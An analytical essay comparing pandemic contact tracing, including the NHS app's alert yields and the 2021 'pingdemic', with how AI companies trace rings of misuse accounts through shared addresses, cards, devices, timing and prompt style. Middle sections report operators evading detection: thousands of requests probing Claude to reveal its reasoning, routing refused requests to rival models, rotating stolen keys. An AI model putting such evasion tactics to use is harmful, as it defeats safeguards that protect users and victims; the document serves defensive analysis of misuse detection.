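Wymant and colleagues estimated in two ways how many cases the app prevented in its first three months. Their model multiplied the number of alerts by the share of alerted people who were infected, the infections timely quarantine could prevent, how well people complied, and the length of the chain of further infections each person would have started. It gave 284,000 cases averted (range 108,000 to 450,000). Their comparison between neighbouring areas gave 594,000 (range 317,000 to 914,000). About 1.9 million cases were recorded over the same period.

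These totals are large for an app that found a quarter of a case per trace because they include whole chains of infection. About 100,000 of the 1.7 million people it alerted (6%) later tested positive, and even the lower estimate is that the app prevented nearly three cases for each of them. An infected person who stays at home protects the people they would have infected, and anyone those people would have gone on to infect, for as long as the wave lasts.

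The higher estimate is twice the lower. It may be too high, since areas with many app users may also have been more careful in other ways. The lower estimate may be too low, since the model leaves out the possibility that some users kept their distance from others because they knew the app was running. The researchers thought the truth probably lay in between. Several of them had built the app or advised the government on it, so they had a stake in the result, but they published both estimates and the reasons to doubt each.

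The model's results are also sensitive to how well people followed quarantine rules. In one set of British surveys, only 11% of people in quarantine said they had followed the rules properly, while in another, more than 80% reported high compliance. The researchers chose a middle value, assuming that quarantine prevented 61% of the infections it could have prevented.

Kendall and colleagues counted about 7 million alerts in the first year and used a similar model to estimate that these averted about a million cases (range 450,000 to 1.4 million) and 9,600 deaths (4,600 to 13,000). That is about seven alerts for each case averted. In the first three months, the figure was six by the model and three by the comparison between areas.

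### The "pingdemic" of July 2021

In the summer of 2021, infections rose steeply just as England was lifting almost all its restrictions. The Independent reported that the app sent 520,194 alerts in the week to 7 July and 618,903 the following week. In the week to 21 July it sent a record 689,313, and newspapers called the rise in alerts the "pingdemic".

People who received an alert were supposed to stay at home for up to ten days, which left employers short of staff. Supermarkets said the absences threatened food supplies, according to DW's *British supermarkets warn of 'pingdemic'* (2021). A trade body said up to 1,000 pubs had closed temporarily, at an average cost of £9,500 a week each, according to the BBC's *NHS Covid-19 app in England and Wales tweaked to notify fewer contacts*. The government allowed some key workers, such as those in food distribution, to take daily tests instead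 of staying at home.

The app sent fewer than half of the instructions to quarantine, though it got most of the blame. Ferretti and colleagues counted more than 1.5 million instructions a week at the peak from human tracers and the app combined.

*Scientist behind NHS Covid app begs people not to delete it*, a Daily Mirror article by Bagot from that July, cites a YouGov poll in which one in five users had turned off contact tracing and one in ten had deleted the app. The scientist was Christophe Fraser, the app's chief scientific adviser and a co-author of the studies by Wymant, Kendall and Ferretti. He wanted people to keep the app, but also wanted the government to replace quarantine with regular testing now that so many people were vaccinated.

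Until 2 August, if a user tested positive without having symptoms, the app alerted everyone they had been close to in the five days before the test. The government then cut this to two days. Its announcement, *NHS COVID-19 app updated to notify fewer contacts to isolate* (2021), said that the risk threshold had not changed and that the same number of high-risk contacts would be told to isolate.

*The effect of notification window length on the epidemiological impact* (Leng, Hill and colleagues, 2022) modelled both windows, and its results are hard to reconcile with that promise. If everyone used the app and followed its instructions, the five-day window would reduce onward transmission by 52% and the two-day window by only 32%. The older contacts were therefore worth alerting, at least in principle. The shorter window would do better only if the longer one drove away more than four in ten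 of the people who would otherwise use the app and follow its instructions.

The YouGov figures fall short of Leng and colleagues' threshold. So does the drop in the number of phones with contact tracing switched on, which Kendall and colleagues put at 13.9 million in late June and 10.6 million in late September, about a quarter fewer. On these numbers, the five-day window was probably still better for controlling the virus. But they don't show how many people kept the app running and ignored it, and the threshold includes those people too.

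The July alerts were very numerous, but that doesn't show whether they were wrong. *Expert reaction to latest weekly NHS COVID-19 app statistics* (Science Media Centre, 2021) collected comments from several specialists after the number of alerts fell by 43% in one week. Fraser and two others pointed out that cases had fallen as well. Paul Hunter, a professor of medicine, put the drop in daily cases at 43% too, from 50,955 to 28,968. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, took the match as a sign that the app was working well.

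The match between alerts and cases is weaker evidence that the alerts were right than it seems, because the number of alerts would still have risen and fallen with the number of cases if the app had alerted four strangers at random for every positive test. The match does show that the app hadn't suddenly started sending more alerts per positive test, and that people deleting the app didn't cause most of the fall in alerts.

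It is more informative to compare alerted users with users who had received no alert. Throughout June and July, recently alerted users were more likely to test positive than other users, so the alerts still identified people at higher risk. But the gap was much narrower than in May. Kendall and colleagues think this was mainly because the virus had become so common, and perhaps partly because some people deleted the app after an alert and never reported the positive test that followed.

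Some alerts were probably unnecessary. Philip Scott, a health informatics specialist at the University of Portsmouth, asked why the app had looked back further than human tracers did, and said the difference may have led to many pointless alerts. The one-hour analysis by Ferretti and colleagues, published two years later, also implies that the app could have avoided sending most of those people home and still been nearly as effective. But the rules had included those short contacts from the beginning. In July, the same rules applied when there were far more cases and people had started going out again.

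### Why 6% was good enough

Whether a 6% yield is acceptable depends on how much each alert disrupts people's lives and how much harm it prevents. Wymant and colleagues' two estimates of deaths averted in the autumn of 2020, 4,200 and 8,700, work out to one death averted for roughly every 400 or 200 alerts. If each alert kept someone at home for ten days, each life saved took between 2,000 and 4,000 days of quarantine, or about five to eleven years of one person's time. Many people would accept that trade, especially when the days are spread over hundreds of people who each lose less than a fortnight. Some would also lose wages, which is one reason the researchers wanted the government to give people in quarantine financial support.

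By July 2021 alerts with the same yield prevented far less harm. The government credited the app with averting 50,000 cases in the first three weeks of the month, when it sent about 1.83 million alerts, or one case for every 37. Vaccines had also made the disease less deadly. Kendall and colleagues used a death rate of 0.2% of cases for that wave, compared with 1.5% to 1.9% for the earlier ones. On those figures the app averted about 100 deaths in three weeks, or one for every 18,000 alerts. It also averted an estimated 1,600 hospital admissions, which this comparison leaves out. The government didn't explain how far along each chain of infection it had counted averted cases, so the true contrast with 2020 may be smaller. But the contrast is large enough that it would remain even if the estimates were considerably wrong. On 16 August the government stopped asking fully vaccinated contacts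 in England to isolate and advised them to take a test instead.

The low yield was easier to defend in 2020 for two other reasons. First, nobody could quickly tell the infected contact from the other sixteen. A test taken soon after exposure often misses the virus, and by the time symptoms showed who was infected, that person might already have infected others. Second, the sixteen healthy people didn't have to prove the alert was wrong to leave quarantine, because it ended after a fixed number of days whether or not someone had caught the virus.

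## How does a ring of accounts differ from an outbreak?

An outbreak grows when one person infects another, whereas a misuse ring grows when someone opens more accounts. Findings from contact tracing therefore safely carry over to accounts only if they don't depend on infection.

A contact tracing app records when two phones are near each other because the virus may have passed between their owners. Sharing a payment card doesn't spread harm from one account to another. It matters only as a sign that one person controls both accounts, and that sign may be wrong.

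The secondary attack rate has no direct counterpart in account linkage. An investigator can calculate the share of linked accounts that belong to the ring in the same way, but that share depends on how each operator set up the accounts. The secondary attack rate depends on the virus and on how people meet, so last month's figure is a rough guide to this month's. If one operator pays for forty accounts with a single card and another uses a new card for each, tracing shared cards from a flagged account will find the whole of the first ring but no other accounts in the second.

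### Control, resemblance and copying

*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) illustrates the problem with two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Ian may have copied Joey, or caught a parasite from him that takes away the fear of falling. They may have become friends because they both like thrills, an example of homophily, which is the tendency of similar people to form ties. Or the bridge may have been collapsing. Restraining Joey makes Ian less likely to jump if Joey influenced or infected him, but makes no difference in the other cases.

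These explanations are hard to tell apart by watching. Joey's past behaviour is a clue to his hidden tastes. Because friends tend to be alike, it is also a clue to Ian's tastes, and so to what Ian will do next. Joey's jump can therefore predict Ian's without having caused it. Shalizi and Thomas prove that when the relevant traits are hidden, observation can't separate contagion from homophily without strong further assumptions. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) describes a similar difficulty with shared surroundings, since people with ties to each other are often exposed to the same things.

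Common control of accounts is most like the collapsing bridge, because one outside cause acts on all the accounts. But accounts can also behave alike because their owners have similar aims and tools. Anthropic found that a Russian espionage group, a gang of extortionists and a lone political hacker were unconnected but worked in similar ways. Several of the attackers it investigated used the same publicly available attack software, or versions of it. Copying can also make accounts behave alike, as with the reposted images of President Marcos in OpenAI's "Tech and Tariffs" case.

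The explanation matters most when the company acts. Quarantining an infected person protects the people they would have met, but banning a seed account doesn't stop the other accounts in its ring. It may even make them busier, as when Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool.

One kind of outbreak does look more like a ring. A glossary from Columbia University distinguishes epidemics that pass from person to person from those with a common source, such as polluted drinking water. In the second kind, officials question patients largely to find out what they all ate or drank. *Acute Enteric Disease Outbreaks*, a chapter by Williams, Whitlock and Wise in the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's field manual, lists identifying the source among the main purposes of such an investigation. On this model, linked accounts are mainly evidence about who runs them, which fits Anthropic's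 practice of attributing proxy accounts to an organisation before acting. The model's weakness is that whoever runs a ring, unlike a polluted well, can move after being found.

### How operators respond

The operators of a ring of accounts change their behaviour in response to being traced, whereas a virus evolves but doesn't react to contact tracing. According to Anthropic, the China-based studio behind a network of deceptive dating apps varied the code of more than 20 apps to defeat the similarity checks that app stores use to link them. One AI developer sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, to see which would make it reveal its reasoning. Most of the techniques failed, and the developer used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

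Some operators switch to other models or services. Zhipu gave up trying to copy the cyber skills of Anthropic's Fable model after the model's safeguards got in the way, and turned to an older Claude model and a rival company's model, which its staff thought were less well protected. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that returned after OpenAI exposed it in October 2024. By then the operators were also trying to make videos with other companies' AI tools, so OpenAI could see only part of what they were doing. Carnegie Endowment's *Bots Without Borders* (2026) argues that Russia's propaganda system is designed so that its parts are easy to replace, and that damage to its digital infrastructure hasn't reduced its influence.

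People also reacted to contact tracing, and some turned off the NHS app to avoid being sent home. But most people didn't want to spread the virus, and those who had been exposed usually had reasons to want to know. Users had also chosen to install the app, and most who tested positive agreed to have their contacts alerted. An AI company starts a trace without asking the flagged user's permission, and the user may lose the account as a result. Health workers can learn a great deal by questioning patients, but an investigator who questions an operator reveals the investigation.

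In a pandemic, an earlier alert is almost always better, because it gives an infected contact less time to pass on the virus. Banning an account early also stops harm, and Anthropic says it has shut down several influence operations before they could build an audience. But an early ban can also warn the operators before investigators have found the rest of the ring.

Suppose investigators know of ten accounts in a ring of forty, and each account sends 100 harmful requests a day. If they watched for another week, they would find the other thirty, but if they ban the ten now, the operators will cover their tracks and keep using the rest.

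cost of waiting = 10 accounts × 100 requests × 7 days = 7,000 requests

gain from waiting = 30 accounts × 100 requests = 3,000 requests a day

The benefits of the delay make up for its harm in about two and a half days, provided the banned accounts stay closed. That reasoning works for spam, but not when a single request could help someone make a dangerous virus.

One way out is to block the dangerous requests while leaving the accounts open. Anthropic did roughly this with the military institute's grant application, blocking it before investigating the platform behind it. But users notice when a model refuses. The platform's developer had already built a fallback that sent requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. After the bans, the developer added a test to ensure that such requests never reached Claude. The refusals probably did some good, but they also moved the most worrying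 requests where Anthropic couldn't see them.

### Who a trace can reach

Membership of a ring is harder to define than infection, because accounts under common direction may belong to people who had very different amounts of choice. A person is infected whether or not they knew the risk, and a test gives the same result either way.

Operators, such as the dating-app studio, are at one end. Over two weeks in April 2026, the studio used more than 4,700 AI personas in its apps to talk to at least 25,000 people, and told them the personas were human. Anthropic banned accounts that the studio's employees held directly, along with many throwaway accounts.

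The studio also recruited real people by invitation and mixed them in with the personas at a ratio of about one to three. It paid them for each message, video call and social media follow. Anthropic doesn't say what the studio told them. They made the deception more convincing, but they may not have known how many of the other profiles were fake. Their suggested replies came from another company's model, so a trace of Claude accounts might have missed them.

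Some people working in a scam ring have no real choice. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network of ChatGPT accounts very likely based in Cambodia, probably in or around Poipet, a city that public reporting has linked to scam compounds. Some users wrote advertisements promising recruits flights, meals and work permits. Others kept records of workers' debts and fines, and some conversations referred to apparent detention and escape attempts. OpenAI banned the accounts but said it couldn't determine the circumstances of everyone involved. Links between accounts wouldn't settle this, because a manager and a captive who work in the same building may share an internet address, and a trace would then link both to the ring equally well.

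An unwitting employee has chosen to do the work but doesn't know whom it serves, like the local staff of the false think tank in OpenAI's October 2026 report. According to Antoniuk, the think tank called itself the Social Research Center and claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Its supposed leader, Mia Clark, didn't exist. The local staff produced most of what it published, and according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), they interviewed experts and wrote reports. The claim that they didn't know their real employer should be treated with some caution, because at least part of the evidence comes from the operatives' memos to their bosses, and OpenAI found that the operatives had also taken credit for events they didn't cause. But it would have been odd for them to invent the deception of the staff, and the centre's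 disguise depended on it.

A reseller's customer is further removed from the ring. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes Poison Claude, a service that collected free cloud credits and sold cheap access to Anthropic's models. A configuration error revealed that it had nearly 900 active users. Kirk, who works for the security company Okta, notes that such services often have professional-looking websites, so some buyers may not immediately realise they are breaking the AI company's terms. Some people whose requests pass through a ring haven't even chosen the model. Moonshot's and DeepSeek's customers thought they were using those companies' models when their requests were going to Claude.

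Victims of key theft are at the far end, like the organisation whose AI key the extortionists used for about three weeks. The lone political hacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, switching between them so that the traffic blended in with the real owners'. Anthropic points out that stolen keys help hide criminals because their activity appears to come from the key's owner.

These distinctions affect even precision, the most basic measure of a trace. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a trace reaches 50 accounts, all of which the same group has used. Eight belong to operators, 20 to willing workers, 12 to coerced or unwitting ones, and 10 to victims of theft. Precision is 100% if it counts every account the group used, but 56% (28 of 50) if it counts only those whose owners took part knowingly and willingly. A company that reports only the first figure could be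 accurate and still have punished 22 people who didn't knowingly and willingly take part.

### Stolen keys as infections

The comparison with disease works best for stolen credentials. Criminals trick people into installing malicious software, for instance by hiding it in a copy of a popular video game. The software then collects API keys and session tokens, the small files that keep a user logged in. As with an infection, something harmful reaches the victim through an exposure, and it can come back. Anthropic describes a program that stayed on the victim's device after the compromised account had been reset, found the new login and sent that to the thieves as well. Resetting the account without cleaning the device leaves the victim exposed, like a patient who goes home to the same polluted water after treatment.

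Theft can also spread along links. The extortionists broke into one software provider and used that access to steal data from about 200 of its customers. In such cases an early warning helps the person who receives it, much as an exposure alert did. Kirk mentions a software architect who was billed $25,000 for AI use he had never authorised, and an organisation that was billed nearly $1 million before anyone contained the fraud.

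One could calculate something like a secondary attack rate, such as the share of infected computers whose AI accounts criminals then used. Kirk's team examined stolen data from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries and found thousands of still-valid login tokens for AI services and other technology companies. But the team doesn't report how many of the tokens anyone used, so the rate remains unknown. Many thefts also involve no infection. According to Anthropic, resellers most often get stolen access from keys that customers accidentally left in public code, apps or websites, where thieves search for them.

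### Which lessons survive

Bayes' rule needs only a base rate and a likelihood ratio, so it applies even without contagion. A stricter threshold will still trade recall for precision, and following more hops will still tend to bring in more strangers. All of this holds despite Shalizi and Thomas's difficulty, because a link can help predict who belongs to a ring even if it causes nothing.

The estimates that go into the formula are less reliable than the formula itself. A company will usually calculate its likelihood ratios from rings it has caught, and careless operators, whose accounts share more, are probably easier to catch. If so, the ratios will overstate how well the same links identify accounts run by careful operators. The ratios will also go out of date as operators learn what gave them away.

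Yields from the pandemic, such as the NHS app's 6%, can't be used to estimate what share of linked accounts belong to a ring. The two-day and five-day windows for finding contacts were based on the course of an infection, so they don't help decide how far back to search an account's records.

The main argument for tolerating such a low yield in contact tracing was that stopping one infection also stopped those that would have followed. That argument doesn't apply to bans, because a correct ban stops only what that account would have done, and only until the operators replace it. An AI company that wanted to ban seventeen accounts to catch one would need a different justification, probably that the misuse was extremely dangerous.

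### The case for fraud detection as a model

Banks and online shops may be a better model than outbreaks for tracing a ring of accounts. They have spent decades looking for groups of accounts under common control, run by people who change their methods when caught. They also have to distinguish a thief from the person whose card was stolen, much as an AI company has to distinguish someone using a stolen API key from the key's owner. Much of what AI companies call misuse starts with ordinary fraud to gain access. Anthropic says that illicit distillation typically depends on fake accounts created with stolen cards, logins and keys. Free trials also attract bulk sign-ups, as shops' introductory offers do. Kirk reports that one AI video company offering free trials received more than 105,000 automated sign-up attempts in a month from 251 network addresses, or about 420 per address.

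This argument seems right for the design of a linking system. The graph methods described earlier came from work on bonus abuse, fake reviews and card fraud, and none of them needed a theory of infection.

But there is far less public evidence about the mistakes fraud teams make. Companies have good reason to hide their methods from fraudsters and little incentive to publish how many honest customers they have blocked. He and Loh's study of Grab is unusually open, but even its estimate of precision depended heavily on who checked the labels. Banks can correct some of their mistakes because cardholders complain about payments they didn't make. The owner of a stolen API key may also complain when the bill arrives. But neither complaint shows whether a suspended account belonged to the ring, so an AI company that borrows fraud teams' methods will still need another way to count its errors.

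## What does a shared address, card or device prove?

A link between two accounts is good evidence of common control only if such links are rare between unrelated accounts. Sharing a payment card with a banned account is far more suspicious than sharing its mobile provider, because many strangers share a provider but few share a card.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be. A service has 10 million accounts, and 500 of them belong to one misuse ring. Before an investigator looks at any links, the odds that a given account is in the ring are 500 to 9,999,500, or about 1 to 20,000. Suppose a network link to the seed account is 100 times as common among ring accounts as among unrelated ones, and a card link is 50,000 times as common. Bayes' rule then gives:

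network link: 1/20,000 × 100 = 1/200, which is a probability of about 0.5%

card link: 1/20,000 × 50,000 = 2.5, which is a probability of about 71%

If all 500 ring accounts use the seed's network, a likelihood ratio of 100 means that one in every 100 unrelated accounts uses it too. The network link brings in 100,000 unrelated accounts, while the card link brings in only 200.

Researchers have measured how often strangers share a network address, act at the same time or write alike. There is much less public evidence on how often strangers share a device, card, phone number or email address.

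### Network addresses

An IP address is the number that internet equipment uses to decide where to send data. The phones and laptops in one home usually share one address, so two accounts on it may belong to a couple or to flatmates. But many internet providers put hundreds or thousands of unrelated customers behind one address, using equipment called carrier-grade NAT (network address translation). They do this largely because the older addressing standard, IPv4, allows only 4.3 billion addresses. The customers don't choose this and generally don't know about it.

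Hsu, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses*, measured how common this is using the logs of a large content delivery network, a company that delivers websites from servers near their visitors. One household's traffic varies erratically from hour to hour, but the combined traffic of many households rises and falls in a smooth daily wave. The researchers called an address "massively shared" if a few simple waves could reproduce most of the variation in its traffic. When they added together the traffic of homes that each had their own address in one American network, they needed about 75 homes for the total to pass this test consistently.

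Only 1.6% of active IPv4 addresses passed, but they carried 41% of IPv4 traffic. A link through one of these addresses may be as uninformative as a Bluetooth reading on the Dublin tram. Other addresses are much better evidence. Mishra, Laperdrix and colleagues (2020) note that customers share home IP addresses less often than mobile ones. Two accounts on an ordinary home connection probably belong to people who at least know each other.

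The investigator therefore needs to know which kind of address the accounts share. In October 2025, Giotsas and Fayed of Cloudflare, which runs a content delivery network, described a classifier for this purpose in *One IP address, many users*. They say their main difficulty was finding examples to train it on, because nothing in a web request reveals whether the address is shared.

They collected examples from several public sources. Over 9,000 measurement probes around the world traced the route from their own connection to its public address, and certain reserved addresses along the way revealed the provider's translation equipment. Some providers also put a tag such as "cgnat" in the public name of an address. To find VPNs and proxies, which people use to hide their location or connect to an employer's network, the researchers searched public directories and subscribed to several services.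 In total, they collected more than 200,000 carrier-grade addresses, 180,000 VPN and proxy addresses, and nearly 900,000 addresses with a single subscriber.

The classifier measured how varied the traffic from each address was, including the mix of browsers, the range of websites visited, and the numbering and timing of connections. It did the same for the surrounding block of 256 addresses, which was more informative than the address itself. Tested on blocks left out of its training data, it put 98% of addresses in the right category. Always guessing "single subscriber" would have scored about 69%, because most of the examples were of that kind. *An Internet-wide view of large-scale IP Sharing*, an earlier set of slides by Giotsas, Fayed and colleagues, reports 96% accuracy on separate data from a mobile provider and a list of proxies, so the result doesn't seem to depend much on the choice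 of examples.

An AI company could also count how many of its accounts use each address and give less weight to addresses with many accounts, as Malloy and colleagues did for COVID-19 contacts. But the count can mislead where the company has few customers. An address with three accounts on the AI service may serve a thousand households, and the three account holders may never have met. The timing of each login matters too, because some internet providers give a customer a new address every day or so and reassign the old one to somebody else.

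The advertising industry has tried for years to link IP addresses to people. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, reports on a study that checked nearly a billion commercial records and found that only 16% of the matches between IP and email addresses were right. An AI company should do better, because it sees its own users log in and doesn't have to buy guesses from data brokers. Even so, it would only know that an account had used an address, not who else had used it.

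### The unequal burden of shared addresses

People who share a carrier-grade address are already restricted because of other people's behaviour. Giotsas and Fayed found that Cloudflare's customers, who run the websites it protects, limited traffic from these addresses three times as often as traffic from other addresses, even though it was no more likely to come from bots. Cloudflare's software labelled 4.8% of requests as automated at the typical carrier-grade address, compared with 4.7% at the typical address elsewhere. The average was lower for carrier-grade addresses, at 7% against 13.1%.

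The likely reason is volume. Carrier-grade addresses send about 16 times as many requests as unshared ones, according to Giotsas and colleagues, but a website that limits requests per address is in effect setting that limit for one household. The threefold figure counts addresses rather than people. Limiting a crowded address may slow down hundreds of visitors at once, so the difference in the number of people affected is probably much larger.

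The burden is heaviest in Africa and South Asia, where the number of internet users per available address is highest. Giotsas and Fayed attribute this to registries having given out the largest blocks of addresses decades ago, mainly to organisations in North America and Europe, which left fewer for countries that came online later. Africa also has more people behind each carrier-grade address than other regions, judging by the number of different browsers on each one.

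Hsu and colleagues found a similar divide by a different method. Massively shared addresses carried 54% of the IPv4 traffic from internet providers in Asia, 51% in Africa and 50% in South America, but only 29% in North America and 23% in Europe. In Nigeria, they carried 83% of all IPv4 traffic. If an AI company treated every shared address as equally suspicious, its traces would reach many more strangers in Nigeria than in most of Europe, even if its investigators were unbiased.

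*On IP Addresses as Identifiers of Internet Users and Services*, a Stanford-led paper from 2026 by Habib, Singanamalla and colleagues, questions the usual explanation. The researchers analysed one day of requests to Cloudflare from 195.8 million addresses, after filtering out bots. Just 5% of the addresses sent 55% of the requests. The researchers saw at least two user agents, the short descriptions that browsers send of themselves, on 44% of addresses, and more than 7,000 on one address. The 44% figure includes some addresses used by only one person, because a person's phone and laptop have different user agents. It also misses some shared addresses, because the researchers had only one request in every thousand and many people use identical browsers.

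They then tested the usual explanations for why traffic was more concentrated in some countries than others. The number of addresses per person explained almost none of the variation, with correlations of 0.19 and −0.15 on their two measures. Mobile device use and the dominance of one provider didn't explain it either. They conclude that concentration seems to follow providers' individual technical decisions, and that nobody can tell in advance which users will suffer. Fayed co-authored both this paper and the Cloudflare study, so the disagreement isn't simply between two separate groups of researchers.

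The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because Habib and colleagues measured how unevenly people were spread across a country's addresses. A country with a thousand users on every address would score zero for unevenness, so their result is only weak evidence against scarcity as a cause of crowding. The evidence that people in Africa and much of Asia share addresses more often is strong, but the reason is still open. The regional difference matters more to an investigator than its cause, because a shared address is weaker evidence of a link where sharing is more common.

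### Devices, cards and contact details

A device link is usually better evidence than an address link, but how much better depends on what the company can see. A phone app may be able to read an identifier that belongs to one handset. A website usually has to rely on a fingerprint, a combination of details such as the browser version, screen size, installed fonts and time zone. Two new phones of the same model with the same settings can have the same fingerprint, and so can a hundred office laptops that one IT department set up. Even a perfect identifier identifies a device rather than the person using it. Families share tablets, students share library computers, and people sell their old phones.

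Device identifiers also change, though less than addresses do. PPC Land reports television advertising research in which device identifiers were 71% consistent from one month to the next, compared with 57% for IP addresses. These figures may not apply to an AI service, but they suggest that recall falls quickly for traces based on old records. Disguise reduces recall further, although it can itself be a clue, as it was for Grab's fraud team.

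A card number is probably the most specific of the common links. Unlike an address, it can't be assigned to a thousand strangers by their internet provider. The families and workplaces that share a card are usually small and easy to recognise, since their accounts often have the same surname or company email domain.

Stolen cards are a harder case. If a criminal uses one to pay for forty accounts, and the card's owner also has a subscription, the card links the victim to the ring as firmly as it links the forty accounts to each other. An investigator can often identify the victim's account from the order of events, because it will probably be older and have months of normal payments. But an automatic rule that bans every account on the card would ban the victim too. Card links are unavailable for free accounts and for many customers who pay through a cloud company or an app store.

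A shared phone number or email address is much stronger evidence of a link between accounts than a similar one. Two accounts that signed up with the same number have a specific link, though parents sometimes register their children's accounts, and phone companies give old numbers to new customers. The accounts in a ring may all have email addresses made of two words and four digits, but so do many people who add their birth year to their name. Employers and universities also give thousands of people addresses in the same format.

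Investigators may also find a connection after the fact, since anyone who studies twenty addresses from a ring for long enough will notice something they have in common. The pattern is evidence only once the investigator has counted how many ordinary accounts fit it too, which is easy for the company because it already has the full list of accounts.

### Accounts that act together

People who run a ring of accounts often have to work fast with limited equipment. *SynchroTrap*, a system that researchers and engineers built for Facebook and Instagram, relied on this to find such rings. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes 450 accounts that posted spam photos for diet pills. Over a week, these accounts uploaded in bursts from a few IP addresses, while 450 ordinary accounts uploaded at scattered times from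 addresses all over the network.

SynchroTrap compared accounts in pairs. Two actions counted as a match if they involved the same object, such as an IP address or a page that both accounts had followed, and took place within a set time of each other, such as an hour. It then calculated how similar the two accounts were:

similarity = matched actions ÷ all actions by either account, with each match counted once

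Suppose one account logged in ten times in a week and another logged in eight times, with six logins in common. Together they made twelve distinct logins, so their similarity is 6 ÷ 12, or 50%. The software grouped similar accounts into clusters and marked any cluster above a certain size as malicious. An account could join a cluster by resembling just one member, which is efficient but lets errors build up along a chain of links.

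In one month, SynchroTrap found more than two million malicious accounts in 1,156 campaigns. Security specialists checked a random sample and judged that over 99% of them were malicious. That precision may not carry over to AI services. People don't normally follow the same fifty strangers on Instagram within the same hour, but many honest customers of an AI company run software that sends requests on the hour, or retries them all at once after an outage. A class of students may also start the same assignment on the same evening.

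*A Synchronized Action Framework for Responsible Detection of Coordination on Social Media* (2021) recommends a short time window, which reduces the number of ordinary users who match by chance. But the busiest accounts will still match one another fairly often.

Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) show how serious this problem is in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior integrating evidence from multiple indicators*. They studied nine covert influence campaigns that a social media platform had already identified, and compared what accounts had posted rather than when. Their method randomly shuffles the hashtags, links and reposts among the accounts that shared them, while keeping each account's level of activity and each item's popularity the same. The shuffled data show how alike two accounts would look by coincidence.

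Two accounts that had each used ten hashtags typically had a similarity of about 0.2 by chance, on a scale from 0 to 1. For two accounts with 500 uses each, the figure was above 0.9. In data from a Cuban campaign, the researchers found two pairs of accounts with almost the same similarity, about 0.74. A score that high would occur by chance less than 1% of the time for the less active pair, but more than 90% of the time for the more active pair. A company that set one similarity threshold for everyone would treat the two pairs alike, and its false alarms would fall mainly on its heaviest users.

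Even with this correction, accuracy varied widely between campaigns. On average, the best version of the method ranked a random campaign account above a random ordinary account 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was close to 100% for one Venezuelan campaign but only 34% for an Iranian one, where the ordinary accounts looked more coordinated than the campaign accounts. The method could score only accounts that had posted enough, which excluded about half of the known campaign accounts.

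Some campaigns may be hard to tell from ordinary activity. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) reports only small differences between ordinary accounts and those in two campaigns, from Venezuela and Uganda, and suggests that campaigns are hardest to distinguish when real people run the accounts. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (2026) warns that software that searches for tightly connected groups will nearly always find some, even if every account is acting independently. An investigator who starts from a seed account has some protection against this, because they already have a reason to look at one member of the group.

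### Repeated prompts and writing style

Near-identical prompts were central to Anthropic's distillation cases, and they are a good sign that software is writing the requests. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, were cleaning a large public collection of chatbot conversations when they found some from different users that began or ended with the same 50 characters. They checked these by hand and found that most had come from bots.

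But automation can be legitimate, and many unrelated people can use the same software. A coding tool, for example, may automatically add the same long block of instructions to the start of every customer's session. Pham and colleagues had to delete such text before they could study how people wrote. Popular prompts also circulate on social media, and thousands of people paste them in unchanged. As with email patterns, the investigator needs to check how many unrelated accounts use the same wording. An odd phrase that appears only in a ring's prompts is much stronger evidence than a long prompt from a public template.

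Writing style can link accounts even if no two prompts are the same. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses language models to match accounts belonging to the same person. One model summarises what each account reveals about its owner. The software then searches for similar summaries, and a stronger model compares the most promising candidates. The method makes a match only if its confidence is high enough.

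The researchers tested this on 987 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They first removed the links and names. From about 89,000 forum accounts, the method picked the right one for 45.1% of the people at 99% precision, compared with 0.1% for an older statistical method. But it matched only 2.8% of users between film discussion groups on Reddit at the same precision. At 90% precision, the share it matched rose from 3.1% of users who had mentioned just one film in both places to 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten.

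The method mostly relies on what people write about, such as their job, city and hobbies, and much less on how they write. That is a drawback for tracing a misuse ring, because its accounts may contain little about anyone's life. The method also assumes that each account has one author, so it would work poorly on a reseller's account that carries requests from a dozen strangers.

Everyone in those two tests had a match to find, but in a real trace almost nobody does. Lermen and colleagues estimate from another Reddit test that even if only one user in 10,000 had a match, their method would still find at least 9% of the matches at 90% precision. The test was too small to establish this. To be that precise, the method could wrongly link only about one in a million of the users without a match, and the researchers tested it on only 5,000 such users. The estimate must therefore rest on there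 being no false matches among those 5,000. That result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6 in 10,000, at which precision would be below 2%.

Chatbot prompts are also shorter than most forum posts, and the results for them are weaker. Pham and colleagues tried to match anonymous conversations to users whose earlier conversations were known. They set the method so that it wrongly matched one in ten users who weren't in this known group. At that setting, it correctly identified between half and three-quarters of about 30 people who used coding assistants, but only around 10% of users in a general collection of ChatGPT conversations. If the general collection had contained equal numbers of known and unknown users, false matches would have been at least as common as correct ones.

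*PromptPrint* (Patel, Narayan and Patel, 2026) reports that software could pick the author of a single prompt from more than 800 known users 64% of the time. The researchers chose the users with the most prompts, and none of the four filters they describe removed near-duplicates, so the software may sometimes have recognised a bot's template rather than a person's style. It did much worse when the author might not be on the list. When the researchers set it to wrongly match 1% of strangers to a known user, it recognised only about 16% of the known users' prompts. At that setting, a company that compared 10 million accounts with a watchlist about as long as the study's would wrongly flag about 100,000 of them.

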